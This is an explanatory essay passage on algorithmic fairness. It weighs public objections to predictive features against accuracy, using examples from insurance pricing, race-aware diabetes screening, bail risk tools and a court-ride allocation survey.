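People sometimes object to a feature because they are wrong about the facts. Many Americans doubt that credit history has much to do with insurance claims, although it does help predict them. A ban based on that mistake would take away useful information for no good reason. But some of Kiviat's respondents accepted that a feature was predictive and still thought using it was unfair to the individual. Better statistics would not address their objection.

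Majorities can also be prejudiced, or indifferent to burdens that fall on others. The surveys are somewhat reassuring, since most respondents consistently reject the use of race. They are less reassuring about citizenship, which lowered some jobseekers' scores in Austria but wasn't covered by any of the main surveys. Most respondents to a national survey are citizens, and a majority of them might approve of a rule that would never apply to them. Legislators passed anti-discrimination laws partly so that protection from discrimination wouldn't depend on majority support.

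In a survey by Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, respondents called nearly every practice unfair, but the researchers don't think policymakers should ban everything people dislike or find unfair. They point out that many people dislike taxes, but the state needs the money. They add that majority support doesn't always make a practice morally acceptable. They want policymakers to give surveys "some attention", after checking the quality of the data.

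A ban can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of women and men, and each woman costs it €400 a year and each man €600. If it can't consider sex and has no other information to base prices on, it must charge everyone €500 to cover its costs, so each woman pays €100 more than her group's average cost. Some people would call this solidarity, and others would call it a subsidy for men. In kinds of insurance where women cost more, men would pay more than their group's average cost.

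### Diabetes screening without race

In the insurance premium example, money only moves from one group to another. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which a ban makes decisions worse for patients in every group.

Early diagnosis of type 2 diabetes helps patients manage it, but testing costs money and takes time. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues follow earlier research in assuming that a test is worthwhile if a patient's risk of having diabetes is above 1.5 per cent. They used data on about 18,000 American adults from national health surveys between 2011 and 2018 to build two models. One estimates risk from age and body mass index (weight relative to height), and the other also uses race and ethnicity.

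The first model gives everyone of the same age and body mass index the same risk. In reality, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients have a higher risk than white patients with the same values, so the model's estimate is too low for them and too high for white patients. Two imaginary patients show what happens near the threshold:

| | Asian patient, aged 30, body mass index 21.5 | White patient, aged 40, body mass index 20.5 |
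|---|---|---|
| Risk estimated without race | 1.15% | 1.9% |
| Actual rate among similar patients | Nearly 2% | 1.3% |
| Advice without race | No test | Test |
| Advice with race | Test | No test |

Nearly 14 per cent of all Asian patients should expect to benefit from a test that the model without race fails to recommend. About 9 per cent of all white patients should expect more harm than good from a test that the same model recommends.

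The percentages make the loss look larger than it is, because many of these patients are close to the threshold. At a risk of 1.5 per cent, the downsides of testing 1,000 people equal the benefit of finding 15 cases. Testing 1,000 people like the Asian patient in the table would find about 20, so leaving them untested loses a net benefit equal to about five early diagnoses. That loss is real but not huge. A model that also considered family history, for example, might rely less on race.

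Requiring equal outcomes wouldn't help either. To test 85 per cent of each group, doctors would have to test white patients with a 1 per cent risk and turn away Asian patients with a risk of just under 2.5 per cent.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge reasons to leave race out anyway. Some people think it is wrong in principle to make decisions about individuals based on their group. Others fear that medical formulas that include race encourage the belief that races differ by nature, which could harm patients who already distrust the health system. The researchers leave open whether these reasons should prevail, but say that anyone who relies on them should acknowledge the cost of leaving race out.

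The lesson for bail is more limited, because a more accurate estimate can help or hurt the defendant, whereas in medicine it usually helps the patient. Risk tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate the risk that women will reoffend and underestimate it for men, so considering sex would free some women but jail some men.

Adding race also helps only if the data record the right outcome. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on doctors' diagnoses alone, it underestimated diabetes risk for every group, especially Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it considered race. This is probably because people who see doctors less often have more undiagnosed diabetes. Bail programs have a similar problem because they usually learn from arrests. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a program that considers race may treat that difference as a difference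 in risk.

The diabetes example is a good argument against banning race everywhere, but a weaker one against listening to the public. The researchers didn't ask patients whether a screening program should consider race. Many people became more willing to use race in bail decisions after reading how ignoring it could hurt Black defendants, so they might well accept its use in a test that helps patients.

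### Between a ban and a free hand

Designers could use an unpopular feature only after showing how much it improves decisions, whom it harms, and why a less objectionable feature can't replace it. In the Broward County data, this rule would probably exclude race but allow age, because age improves the predictions much more. The rule gives public objections some weight without making them a veto, but someone still has to decide how much improvement is enough.

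Surveys can also show which features need explaining. A lender that knows a feature puzzles customers can tell them how it relates to repayment, though the explanation may not win them over. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that an insurer that used only features it could explain might have to give up some that predict claims. Losing them might be acceptable in car insurance, where slightly more accurate premiums mainly benefit the insurer and the customers who are cheaper to insure. It would be harder to defend in medicine, where a patient could miss a diagnosis because nobody can yet explain why a symptom matters.

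The American rule on credit history is a useful addition for features that most people accept, because it lets applicants show that the usual inference is wrong in their case. Decision-makers can keep using the feature while making exceptions for people with an innocent explanation. But applicants have to know about the rule and have evidence to offer, and those with the least time and education will probably use it least.

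Policymakers can also ask the public about consequences instead of features. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did this with an imaginary city that offers free rides to court, which could keep people out of jail for missing a hearing. Half of the city's 10,000 people with court dates are Black and half are white, but Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a budget of $10,000, the city can get 730 more people to court if it gives about 30 per cent of the rides to Black residents, or 710 if it gives them half.

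The researchers described a similar choice to 144 Americans, chosen to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Only 19 per cent preferred the plan that would keep the most people out of jail. The most popular plan divided the rides in proportion to the population. On average, people wanted 55 per cent of the rides to go to Black residents.

The researchers consider such a poll only one input to a decision and note that it is hard to say whose preferences should count. The people who would need the rides might answer differently from a cross-section of the country. In the imaginary city, an equal division also meant only 20 fewer appearances out of 730, and more people might have chosen the efficient plan if the loss had been 200.
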